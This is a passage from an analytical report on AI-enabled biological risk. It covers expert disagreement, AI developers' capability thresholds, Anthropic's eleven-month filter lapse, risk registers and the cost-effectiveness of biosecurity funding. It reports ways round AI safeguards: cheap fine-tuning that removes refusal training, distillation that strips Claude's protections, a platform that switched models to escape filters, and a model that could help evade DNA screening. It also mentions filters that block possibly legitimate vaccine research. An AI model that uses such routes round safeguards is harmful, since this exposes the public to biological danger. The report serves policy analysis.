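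Kaelber names the biologist Claus Wilke as one of the experts who dismiss the danger. Wilke has worked on designing viruses and uses AI tools himself, and eurydicelives quotes him as saying that new computational methods usually disappoint him when he tries them on his own projects. Moulange answers that engineers have often improved on nature, for example by making stronger materials, and sees no reason to think pathogens are an exception.

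Portside argues that viruses tend to be either highly lethal or highly contagious, because a virus that quickly kills its host has less opportunity to spread. Ebola can kill up to 90% of the people it infects but needs close contact to spread, while measles spreads extremely easily and kills few. The tendency has exceptions, such as smallpox, which spread from person to person and killed around three in ten of those infected. The comparison with materials is also loose, because an engineer can test a beam until it breaks and then improve it, but someone designing a pathogen could not test it this way in human epidemics.

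Experts in this debate mostly consider design tools and chatbots separately. The Frontier Model Forum warned in July 2026 that combining them may create capabilities that don't appear when either is tested alone.

Sceptics such as Wilke should change their minds if a tool could reliably predict, in blind tests on harmless viruses, how changes to a genome affect complex traits in animals. Moulange would have reason to lower his estimate of the worst case if, for several more years, tools succeeded only within well-studied families of simple viruses. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) wants governments to build several layers of defence without waiting for proof of the capability.

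### Models that anyone can download

When a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can monitor its use, refuse requests and close accounts. Developers lose these controls when they let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Moulange says that most specialised biological tools are already fully open, so the choice between open and closed release hardly arises for them. Kaelber doubts that stronger safeguards on chatbots would do much to prevent biological threats, because the tools that matter most for design are a different kind of AI.

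Developers can build safeguards into a language model's weights in two main ways. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, though Moulange notes that users can undo this with a modest amount of further training. They can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moulange estimates that restoring the missing knowledge costs hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing, but he expects the effective computing power a dollar buys to grow about tenfold a year. At that rate, a $300,000 cost would fall to $3,000 in two years.

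Training a model requires suitable data and expertise as well as computing power. Those requirements would stop most novices, but one skilled person could train a model and post it for everyone else to use.

Closed models pose a similar problem when other companies copy them. Anthropic reports that companies have trained models on huge numbers of Claude's answers. Its research found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even if few of the answers concern biology, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping such copying, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

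The September cases show both the use and the limits of safeguards on closed models. In the influenza case, Anthropic's filters confined the researcher to its weakest models, which limited the help available. In the chikungunya case, the platform switched to another company's model. Such filters reduce risk only while models without them are clearly worse.

People who think physical work is the main obstacle have little reason to fear open models. If an attacker lacks materials and practice, an unrestricted chatbot adds little to what they could find online. Open models also help scientists who develop vaccines and treatments. Whether to worry about open release depends heavily on the earlier question about tacit knowledge.

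Moulange proposes that a technical working group spend twelve months building the best safeguards it can for open models. Independent testers could then try to remove them on a fixed budget. If the safeguards held, he should become more optimistic about releasing such models. If the testers broke them cheaply, people who rely on safeguards should put more effort into defences that work whatever model an attacker has, such as detecting outbreaks early.

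### Extreme estimates and the case against probabilities

Some critics accept that AI might help cause an epidemic but reject the high estimates of extinction risk. In a series of essays, *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that figures such as Toby Ord's 1 in 30 have far too little argument behind them. He thinks people who make an extraordinary claim have to defend it in detail. He adds that many specialists doubt anyone could build a pathogen capable of killing everyone.

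Biosecurity researchers, Righetti among them, often reply that they withhold details because publishing them could help an attacker. This is a good reason to withhold them, but it means outsiders must trust a conclusion they cannot check. Eurydicelives accepts that people in "secret rooms" may have better arguments, but says every argument she has seen comes from people who seem not to know how laboratories work. A panel that included sceptics could review the confidential arguments and report whether they justify a high estimate. Thorstad should take the panel's finding seriously if they do, and defenders of high estimates should lower their estimates if they do not.

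Eurydicelives also argues that a successful attack requires so many steps that the product of their probabilities must be very low. This calculation is correct only if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Suppose an attack has seven steps, and one person in ten succeeds at each step 95% of the time, while everyone else succeeds half the time. The average success rate at a single step is 54.5%, which gives 1.4% when raised to the seventh power. But 7.7% of people would complete all seven steps, because capable people make up a growing share of those who remain after each step. The probability of a successful attack may still be small, but multiplying average success rates underestimates it.

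Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to using such probabilities at all. Kapoor also co-wrote the review by Peppin and colleagues. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, by using a well-tested theory, or by having a good record on similar questions, and that none of these is possible for human extinction caused by AI. They conclude that such an estimate is a personal feeling, and that a government should not impose burdens on its citizens because of one.

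In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Rasmussen (2026) makes a related complaint about the "scenarios" that biosecurity specialists like to present. She calls them "speculative historical fiction about pathogens" and says people usually turn to them when they have no evidence.

Such estimates can also gain authority as people repeat them. Moulange puts the probability of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2% and describes this as consistent with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. But the survey's 1.5% was a conditional forecast for 2028 and covered all human-caused epidemics, including those that didn't involve AI. A reader who sees the two figures separately could mistake them for independent estimates that agree.

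Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for extinction, the risk they were writing about. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, forecasters can count some accidents and failed plots, and experiments can test individual steps. This evidence is poor, but it rules out some estimates.

Their critics can also reply that a government cannot avoid judging how large the risk is. If a programme costs $1 billion a year and would halve the risk of an epidemic that does $1 trillion in damage, it is worth its cost when the annual risk is above 0.2%. A minister who rejects it on cost grounds is in effect assuming that the risk is lower, even if she never states a number. However, the median forecasts in the survey by Parry and colleagues lie at or just above 0.2%, and individual answers lie far above and far below it, so the survey does not establish whether the programme is worth funding.

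Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are worth having across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. Kaelber's advice fits this approach well, since he thinks the best defence against AI-designed viruses is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. That ability would save lives even if nobody ever used AI to make a weapon. The approach gives less guidance on measures whose only purpose is to prevent misuse, such as restricting what biologists may ask a chatbot, because their value depends almost entirely on how likely misuse is.

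An inexpensive experiment could test how much weight the forecasts should get. Researchers could ask two similar panels the same question about biological risk in different words, for example as a percentage and as a number of events expected in 10,000 years. If the answers differed tenfold, policymakers should give the forecasts much less weight. If the answers were close, and the same panels also predicted events in biology accurately over the next few years, Narayanan and Kapoor would have less reason to dismiss forecasts of smaller epidemics, though not of extinction.

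## How AI developers decide on biological safeguards

Most AI developers already decide on safeguards by testing whether a model has a particular dangerous ability before they release it, without using the probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. If it has the ability, or the tests cannot rule that out, they release the model only with stronger safeguards. They call the level of ability that triggers these safeguards a capability threshold.

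The largest companies use similar safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use software to block suspicious requests, monitor account activity, and vet users who want the most advanced abilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company may release such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

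In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and described this rating as a precaution. In the system card, the document that accompanies a release, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and used automated monitors to check conversations about biology.

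A High rating can therefore mean either that OpenAI found the ability or that it could not rule the ability out. Anyone who uses the rating as evidence about the risk needs to know which applies.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier. According to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, it considered the 2.53-fold uplift in its planning trial of Claude Opus 4 low enough to keep the risk acceptable but too high to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It released the model with protections called ASL-3, which include real-time filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and measures against theft of the model's weights. Meta's trial of Llama 3 had found no significant uplift for people with little or no training. Under this rule, such a result gives a developer no reason to add protections.

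Anthropic's 2026 system cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers helping better-resourced groups with novel weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19.

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low, with substantial uncertainty. According to *CB Threat Models*, the company later concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, but still described the risk from known weapons in the same words. That rating could be correct, because the ratings take safeguards into account and Anthropic had improved its filters. But the categories are so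 broad that the risk could also have doubled without changing the rating.

The rating did change in August, after Anthropic discovered a mistake. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that an internal setting had switched off the biological filters on the platforms where contractors evaluate the models' answers. The mistake went unnoticed for eleven months and affected about 133 million exchanges from about 50,000 contractors. Many of the firms that hired the contractors had no screening that could stop even an unsophisticated attacker.

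Anthropic used another model to search these exchanges for dangerous biology, and it flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff and 378 from deliberate tests. Reviewers read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic still concluded that other undiscovered faults of this kind were now more likely, and raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low but not negligible". Outsiders cannot tell whether this change means twice the risk or a hundred times.

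The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also redefines CB-2. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the test used to be whether a model could "significantly help" with novel weapons and is now whether it could "functionally substitute" for experts. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new test covers only the replacement of scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways a model could help.

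The objection is serious. A model that lets ten experts do the work of thirty would help them significantly, even if it supplied no expertise they lacked. Anthropic could find that such a model falls below the new threshold even though it would have crossed the old one and the danger would be the same. The company has not announced that any model crosses CB-2.

### Where a probability would enter

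A capability threshold specifies what a model must be able to do before a developer adds safeguards, while a risk threshold specifies what probability of a given amount of harm is too high. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that AI companies did not appear to have set any risk thresholds, although other industries use them routinely. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

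To apply a risk threshold, a developer needs a test of its AI model and the other inputs to a risk model like Righetti's, such as the attempt rate and the death toll. It can use those other inputs to convert a limit on risk into a limit on capability.

Suppose a company decides that its models may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic. If AI affects only science graduates' success in the laboratory, then under Righetti's main inputs the models would reach this limit by raising that success rate from 1% to about 4%, a gain of roughly 3 points. The permitted gain would be about 32 points at the lowest attempt rate in his range and about 0.3 points at the highest. A modest trial could detect a 32-point gain, but hardly any affordable trial could detect a 0.3-point gain.

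The example shows why Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to use. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model. If a company also published the assumptions it uses to estimate deaths from test results, outsiders could challenge them.

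The developer also has to decide whether to count only the risk its own models add. Anthropic distinguishes this marginal risk, measured on top of the risk from other companies' models, from the absolute risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If several companies offer equally capable models without filters, withdrawing one barely reduces the risk. Each company could then truthfully report a marginal risk near zero even if together they made an epidemic several times more likely. A limit on marginal risk alone would therefore be too weak.

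### Severe harm and the National Risk Register

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti concludes that his main AI scenario meets this definition because it adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at $100 billion. The deaths alone meet it, though $100 billion falls short of "hundreds of billions".

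He also models a scenario in which AI helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The annual risk of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year because each epidemic is worse. The increase over the baseline is worth about $440 billion, so this scenario meets both parts of the definition.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm identifies the outcomes the company wants to prevent, but not how unlikely they must be before it can release an AI model. Every epidemic in Righetti's model kills more than 10,000 people, so each would count as severe harm even if its chance were one in a million.

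How serious a risk looks also depends on whether a threshold measures the risk to each person or the total number of deaths. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public "broadly acceptable" below one in a million per plant per year and unacceptable above one in 10,000. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 deaths a year looks severe as a total, but spread over eight billion people it is an annual risk of 1.5 in a million per person, barely above the lower limit. The total is the more useful measure for an epidemic, which would kill many people at once.

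Officials score the likelihood of a reasonable worst case from 1 to 5 in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which covers the most serious risks to the country. They assess likelihood over two years for malicious risks and five years for others, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. The five scores correspond to likelihoods of below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%.

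Righetti argues that his AI scenario would move attacks by lone individuals into a more worrying category in such a register. His estimates are annual, so they need to be converted to two-year estimates before they are compared with the bands.

| Estimate | One year | Two years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, before the AI capabilities | 0.15% | 0.3% | 2 |
| Righetti, after | 1.05% | 2.1% | 3 |
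| Median reviewer, before | 0.1% | 0.2% | Border of 1 and 2 |
| Median reviewer, after | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3 |
| Righetti's model with the lower attempt rate, before | 0.12% | 0.24% | 2 |
| The same, after | 0.28% | 0.56% | 2 |

Without the conversion, Righetti's own estimates would appear to rise by two bands instead of one. With the lower attempt rate from his appendix, the score doesn't change. The register also concerns harm to the United Kingdom, whereas Righetti counts epidemics anywhere, some of which might never reach the UK.

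The government puts the chance of a pandemic at 5% to 25% over five years in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Righetti's 1.05% a year comes to 5.1% over the same period, just inside that range. But the government's scenario allows for up to half the population falling ill, while his threshold is 10,000 deaths worldwide. His figure would justify including the risk in national planning, but it does not mean the risk is as serious as the register's pandemic.

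### Acting without a number

A developer has to choose safeguards before releasing a model, when no harm has yet occurred. Waiting for evidence after the release would take too long, because an epidemic with a 1% annual chance would probably not happen for decades. Omitting a necessary filter is also a worse mistake than adding an unnecessary one, because a company can relax a filter once it has better evidence but cannot undo an epidemic.

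An example with an invented cost shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose safeguards cost society $1 billion a year, mostly in delayed research, and would prevent half of the $100 billion in annual harm that Righetti's scenario adds. They are worth having if the chance that models have reached the capabilities in that scenario is above 2%. With the lower attempt rate, the added harm is about a sixth as large, so the chance must exceed 12%. An inconclusive test rarely justifies 98% confidence that a model lacks these capabilities, but it might justify 88%.

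A company that adds safeguards whenever it "cannot rule out" a capability is relying on an unstated probability. If it said how confident it had to be that a model lacked the capability before releasing it without safeguards, others could judge whether that standard was too strict or too lax.

The main argument against relying on capability thresholds is that crossing one may hardly change the risk. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections weeks before Active Site's laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. In that trial, Opus 4 was one of the models that gave novices no significant benefit. Anthropic's decision was still reasonable, because even the later trial could not rule out that the models had doubled novices' chances of success, but the decision is poor evidence that the danger had risen.

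Precaution can also hinder scientists. The Indian Express article *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that by September 2026 Anthropic was restricting a wider range of biological questions because its newer models could handle more complex research. The company chose to block suspicious work without being certain what the work was for. Some of the blocked work may be vaccine research, and testing a model's abilities cannot measure how much of that research is lost.

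Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that developers reassure themselves with inadequate tests and the belief that attackers lack tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical syntheses to make a bomb. His success shows that a determined individual can learn difficult practical work, though making a virus requires different skills. The case is a reason to distrust an assessment that relies only on attackers' lack of tacit knowledge, but it doesn't establish where a developer should set a threshold.

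Developers also write the thresholds, choose the tests and interpret the results for models they earn money from releasing. Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold set in advance would make it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting a danger, but they warn that it would also give the company a reason to produce a low estimate. A developer that wanted to release a model could lower the assumed attempt rate as easily as it could reword a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears most of the harm.

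### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators can check a company's measurements and compare its models with those of competitors. For instance, SecureBio compared refusal rates and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer high-risk biological prompts than the best models.

Evaluators who see only published material can check less of a developer's work. *Review of the CB risk determination* examines Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the specialised expertise needed for novel weapons, and notes that the finding relies on tests that require a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of, which covered RNA sequence design, dated from May 2026. Outsiders with access to the model and the questions can repeat an automated test fairly cheaply, but a trial with specialists is expensive to repeat, so readers have to trust the company's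 account of it.

Evaluators mostly measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, so better access would not by itself produce an estimate of risk. An estimate also requires judging how many people would misuse the model and what the consequences would be, and a laboratory that tests models has no special knowledge of either.

### The open letter of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and recordkeeping for nucleic acid synthesis, a safeguard outside their own products. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, published the text in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Other signatories include Meta's chief AI officer, leaders of companies that make DNA, and biosecurity specialists.

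The signatories asked legislators to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA, or machines that make it, to screen requests for dangerous sequences and verify that customers are legitimate. DNA providers would also have to keep records of orders and sequences. The signatories wanted Congress to act in its current session. They also asked states to consider requirements based on existing federal and industry guidelines, to avoid conflicting laws.

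*AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the letter under a headline about AI making bioweapons too easy to create. The signatories were more cautious, calling the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" but seeing a real possibility that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have stopped attackers. They gave no probability and wrote that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

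That helps explain why Sayash Kapoor, who rejects using AI extinction probabilities to set policy, could sign alongside Dario Amodei. Screening could stop an attacker who used an unrestricted model or no AI, and many of the largest DNA companies already do it voluntarily. A law would also require it of competitors that don't. The letter did not ask for new restrictions on AI models, so the AI companies were supporting a rule whose direct costs would fall mainly on another industry. Leaders of that industry signed too.

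SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that AI could help an attacker evade screening. If that happened, investigators could use the proposed records to trace an order that had passed the initial check, or to connect several orders that had each seemed harmless on their own. The signatories also expect the prospect of being traced to deter some attackers.

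## How funders use the estimates

Foundations and governments have many possible uses for their money, so they need some idea of what a project to reduce biological risk would achieve per dollar. The basic calculation is to multiply the project's reduction in the probability of a harmful event by the harm the event would cause, then divide the project's cost by the result.

### From a probability to a cost per life

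In Righetti's main AI scenario, attacks by lone individuals cause about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. A programme that costs $100 million and cuts that increase by 1% averts 120 expected deaths a year. That is about $830,000 per death averted if the effect lasts one year, and about $83,000 if it lasts ten.

| Assumption changed | Deaths averted over ten years | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|
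| None | 1,200 | $83,000 |
| Lower attempt rate, from Righetti's appendix | 200 | $500,000 |
| Average deaths instead of the median | About 5,000 | About $20,000 |
| Programme removes 0.1% of the added risk | 120 | $830,000 |
| Programme removes 10% of the added risk | 12,000 | $8,300 |

All five results are good value by the standard Righetti takes from US government guidance, $8.75 million per life, but not for a donor who could pay for malaria prevention instead. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life. To match that, the $100 million programme would have to remove about 17% of the added risk for ten years.

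The share of the risk that a programme removes has the least evidence to support it. Forecasters have at least debated how likely an epidemic is, but the 1% reduction in this example is an assumption.

### Adding extinction to the calculation

Donors who fund biosecurity rather than bed nets often do so because they count the small chance that an epidemic would end humanity, and with it all future generations. Millett and Snyder-Beattie published an influential version of this calculation in 2017. They considered spending about $250 billion over a century to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. The World Bank had estimated that such improvements would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that the programme would cut the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone trying to cause extinction would probably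 design a pathogen to defeat medicine.

Their formula for the cost of saving one year of life is

*C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*)

where *C* is the cost, *N* the expected number of events in a century, *L* the years of life lost in each, and *R* the share of the risk that the programme removes. For extinction, they supposed that humanity would otherwise have kept a population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. They rounded the result to 10^16 years of life. With the 2% extinction risk from the 2008 Oxford survey, the programme saves 0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01, or 2 trillion, years of life at 12.5 cents each. Against attacks that kill tens of thousands of people, the same programme costs at least $250,000 per year of life, even though it prevents a fifth of the deaths.

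They repeated the calculation with two much lower estimates of extinction risk. They based one on the pattern of deaths in past attacks and wars. For the other, they took a published estimate of how often research on dangerous pathogens might cause a pandemic and assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction or permanent collapse. They called the one-in-10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary".

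Thorstad makes two objections to the arithmetic. First, it implicitly assumes that a programme that reduces the risk in this century will also reduce it thousands of centuries from now, which is unlikely. Second, humanity faces other dangers. If the total risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to last only a few more centuries even if it survives an engineered pandemic, because something else will probably wipe it out.

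He replaces the fixed future of 10^16 years of life with one that depends on the total risk. A century with 10 billion people contains 10^12 years of life. If *b* is the extinction risk from biology in a century and *r* is the total extinction risk, a 1% cut in *b* during this century alone saves

10^12 × 0.01*b* / *r*

years of life. With *r* at 20%, dividing by *r* multiplies the value of one century by five, whereas Millett and Snyder-Beattie in effect multiplied it by 10,000.

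| Source of the extinction estimate | Original cost per year of life | With 1% total risk per century | With 20% total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | $0.13 to $5 | $25 to $500 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Research on dangerous pathogens | $31 to $1,600 | $3,100 to $156,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million |
| Past attacks and wars | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 |

The last two columns apply Thorstad's formula to the original inputs. His table has lower costs in the survey row, apparently because he copied the survey's lower estimate as 0.5% instead of 0.05%. Correcting this error strengthens his conclusion. GiveWell's figure for bed nets works out at about $100 per year of life, and only the survey estimate combined with a low total risk gives a competitive cost. Surprisingly, the method also implies that the more likely someone thinks extinction from other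 causes is, the less she should pay to prevent extinction from a pandemic.

Defenders of the original calculation reply that the danger may be temporary. If the total risk were 10% a century for three centuries and then fell almost to zero, cutting this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points would cut the risk over all time by 0.008 points, so most of the benefit would reach the distant future. Even if a funder gives the full million-year future only a 1% chance, that chance is worth 10^14 years of life, as much as 100 more centuries for certain. The 1% column shows the resulting costs. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely humanity is to become permanently safe, and no biosecurity survey has included that question.

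Thorstad also doubts that the population would stay at 10 billion. If birth rates settle below replacement level, as many demographers expect, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, according to one projection. At 80 years each, they would live about 2 trillion years in total, several thousand times fewer than in the original calculation.

Funders who care mainly about people alive now can avoid these questions, but the case for spending is then weaker. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits by 5% a year, the cost per year of life saved was $1,300 to $52,000 with the survey estimate and at least $190,000 with either of the other estimates. They considered anything below $100,000 reasonable by the standards of health care in rich countries. The case based on present generations therefore depends on the survey, which they thought unreliable. They recommended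 funding more research on the risks before committing large sums.

*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies more government spending on events that would kill at least 5 billion people. This is plausible. If $100 million lowered the probability of such an event by one in a million, it would save 5,000 lives in expectation, at $20,000 each. That is four times GiveWell's figure but a tiny fraction of what the US government will pay to save a life. However, it is hard to know whether any particular $100 million would have that effect.

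### What Coefficient Giving has published

Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest private funders of work on catastrophic biological risk. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, co-author of the 2017 calculation, runs its biosecurity programme. According to Longterm Wiki, which summarises the fund's page, the programme has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million. In its *Request for Proposals* (2026), which closed in May, the foundation said it expected to direct more than $100 million that year.

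Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* and the 2026 call give general reasons for funding, and neither cites a forecast or states a probability. *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* described natural pandemics as one of the biggest current risks to global welfare, and said that the risk from engineered ones may grow and that COVID-19 had strengthened the foundation's resolve. The 2026 call refers to unprecedented progress in AI and biotechnology and to "accelerating risks", and lists viruses engineered with AI tools and mirror bacteria among the possible dangers.

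Snyder-Beattie has estimated a 1% to 3% risk that a biological catastrophe will cause human extinction in our lifetimes, and the foundation may do unpublished calculations when it investigates a grant. But no published estimate appears to have determined how much it spends or on what. Citing its grants as evidence that the risk is high therefore means relying on a small team's judgement, which may rest on the same surveys and arguments as everyone else's.

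Funders have long relied on judgement. In an early investigation of biosecurity, GiveWell called the expected harms of different biological risks "extremely difficult to estimate and compare", but it was still concerned that research could produce a pathogen significantly more harmful than any in nature.

The call's four priorities differ in how much their value depends on AI.

| Priority | Examples | How much AI's contribution matters |
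|---|---|---|
| Stopping transmission | Respirator stockpiles, air filters, disinfectant vapours | Little |
| Safeguards and governance | Tests of AI models, attempts to defeat their safeguards, screening of DNA orders | A great deal for work on models, less for screening |
| Policy and advocacy | Laws on screening, public stockpiles, rules on mirror bacteria | Varies by project |
| Building the field | Fellowships, events, journalism | Varies by project |

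In its work on AI, Coefficient Giving wants tests rigorous enough that a bad result would "unambiguously prompt action". It suggests studying whether models can help experts with novel pathogens, since there is less evidence about experts than about any other group. It also wants to know how quickly freely downloadable models are catching up. Such projects would improve the estimates as well as respond to them, which fits the 2017 paper's advice to pay for research first.

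Other philanthropists support some of the same organisations. Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell* reports a $150,000 grant to Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving also supports. It also recommends SecureBio, whose detection work had received $3.43 million from Open Philanthropy. These organisations may be unusually good, but in a field this small, funders may also be learning of projects from the same people.

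### Money from AI companies and governments

AI companies contribute partly by giving defenders access to their models. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) promises government scientists, public health agencies and other vetted groups access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research. The company also plans to support faster development of vaccines and treatments, early warning of outbreaks, better diagnostics, and ways to measure whether these efforts help. The plan gives no funding amount or estimate of the risk. It describes success as earlier warning and more effective countermeasures but sets no numerical targets, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the company has kept its promises.

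In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, which is separate from the company but has almost the same board, granted $17.2 million to SecureBio's detection division. This is a large grant for the field, about a sixth of what Coefficient Giving expected to direct in the whole year. The Foundation's wealth is its stake of about a quarter in OpenAI, so how much it can spend on defences depends on the commercial success of a company whose models have added to concern about biological risk.

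Governments spend far more than private funders. The US federal government was due to spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who knew of no quantitative assessment of how much this reduced the risk of attacks or pandemics. The figure is old and covers much more than engineered pathogens, but one per cent of it would exceed the $100 million that Coefficient Giving planned to direct in 2026. A foundation that persuaded a government to redirect a small part of its spending could therefore achieve more than through its own grants, which may be one reason the call includes advocacy. Projects aimed at catastrophic biological risks receive only a small share of health security funding, according to 80,000 Hours.

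Some public measures cost very little by comparison. In 2017 the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had a support staff of three and a budget below $1 million a year. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had an annual budget of about $77 million.

The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) reports that the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former senior US policymakers, added AI as the sixteenth item on its list of technology priorities after a public meeting on June 4, 2026. The Commission wants the United States to invest in disease surveillance and medical countermeasures that use AI, in tracing the source of an attack, in testing AI models, and in screening DNA orders. It bases this on what AI systems can now do, such as giving useful technical guidance on engineering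 pathogens, and its announcement gives no probability of an attack. The Commission can only recommend public spending.

Other recommendations concern existing programmes. In February, The Republic of Agora (2026) published recommendations that the US government renew and fund the core of its main pandemic preparedness law and keep the national stockpile of medical supplies, and that the White House work with AI companies on biosecurity. The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list reducing the use of AI to develop bioweapons, alongside a national network of biosecurity centres and genetic sequencing in hospitals to identify infections quickly.

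Greater concern about AI does not guarantee more funding for outbreak response. The head of Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, warns in *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2026) that donor governments are cutting the aid that pays for outbreak response and spending more on conventional defence. The essay also claims that AI has made the threat "exponentially greater", which goes well beyond what the surveys and laboratory trials have found.

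### Defences that work against any pathogen

Gavi's head argues that, for public health, it may not matter whether a pathogen is natural or man-made, because the response is much the same. If so, a funder who doubts the AI estimates could still justify preparedness spending by the risk of natural epidemics. The historical estimate by Marani and colleagues implies at least 42,500 expected deaths a year from large, mostly natural epidemics (1.7% of 2.5 million).

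Suppose two programmes each cost $100 million. For one year, one cuts only the risk that AI adds, by 1%, and the other cuts deaths from all large epidemics by 1%.

| | AI adds 12,000 deaths a year | AI adds 2,000 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Programme against AI-enabled attacks | 120 averted, $830,000 each | 20 averted, $5 million each |
| Programme against all epidemics | 545 averted, $183,000 each | 445 averted, $225,000 each |

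If AI adds only a sixth as much risk as expected, the first programme loses five sixths of its value and the second loses less than a fifth. The comparison assumes that a 1% cut costs the same in both cases. World Bank estimates suggest that this is reasonable for the general programme, even though it has to reduce deaths from every kind of epidemic. The Bank estimated that improving health systems would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least 20% of pandemics, which works out at no more than $95 million to $170 million a year for each 1%. There is no comparable estimate for the programme against AI-enabled attacks, and a cheap, effective safeguard could do far better than the table suggests.

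General defences also help against attackers who adapt. Snyder-Beattie's post *The four pillars* argues that preparing against a list of known agents leaves too many ways for a creative attacker to cause harm. The Soviet weapons programme, for example, tried to make plague that resisted many antibiotics. The post proposes personal protective equipment, physical barriers and sterilisation for buildings, early detection, and medical countermeasures that scientists can develop quickly once an outbreak begins.

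A respirator physically filters particles from the air, whatever genes they contain. The reusable type that Snyder-Beattie favours can be stored for about 20 years, which lowers the cost per life because it needs replacing less often. Cleaning the air also removes or kills germs before people breathe them in, and it would reduce ordinary infections in years without a catastrophe.

Detection has to be general for a different reason, which is that an engineered virus might lack the signs most surveillance looks for. Blueprint Biosecurity's *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection* explains that these signs are recognisable symptoms or molecular features that scientists have chosen in advance. SecureBio instead sequences the genetic material in waste water and nasal swabs without choosing beforehand what to look for. Early warning saves lives only if someone acts on it, so its value depends partly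 on the stockpiles and response plans that other funders pay for.

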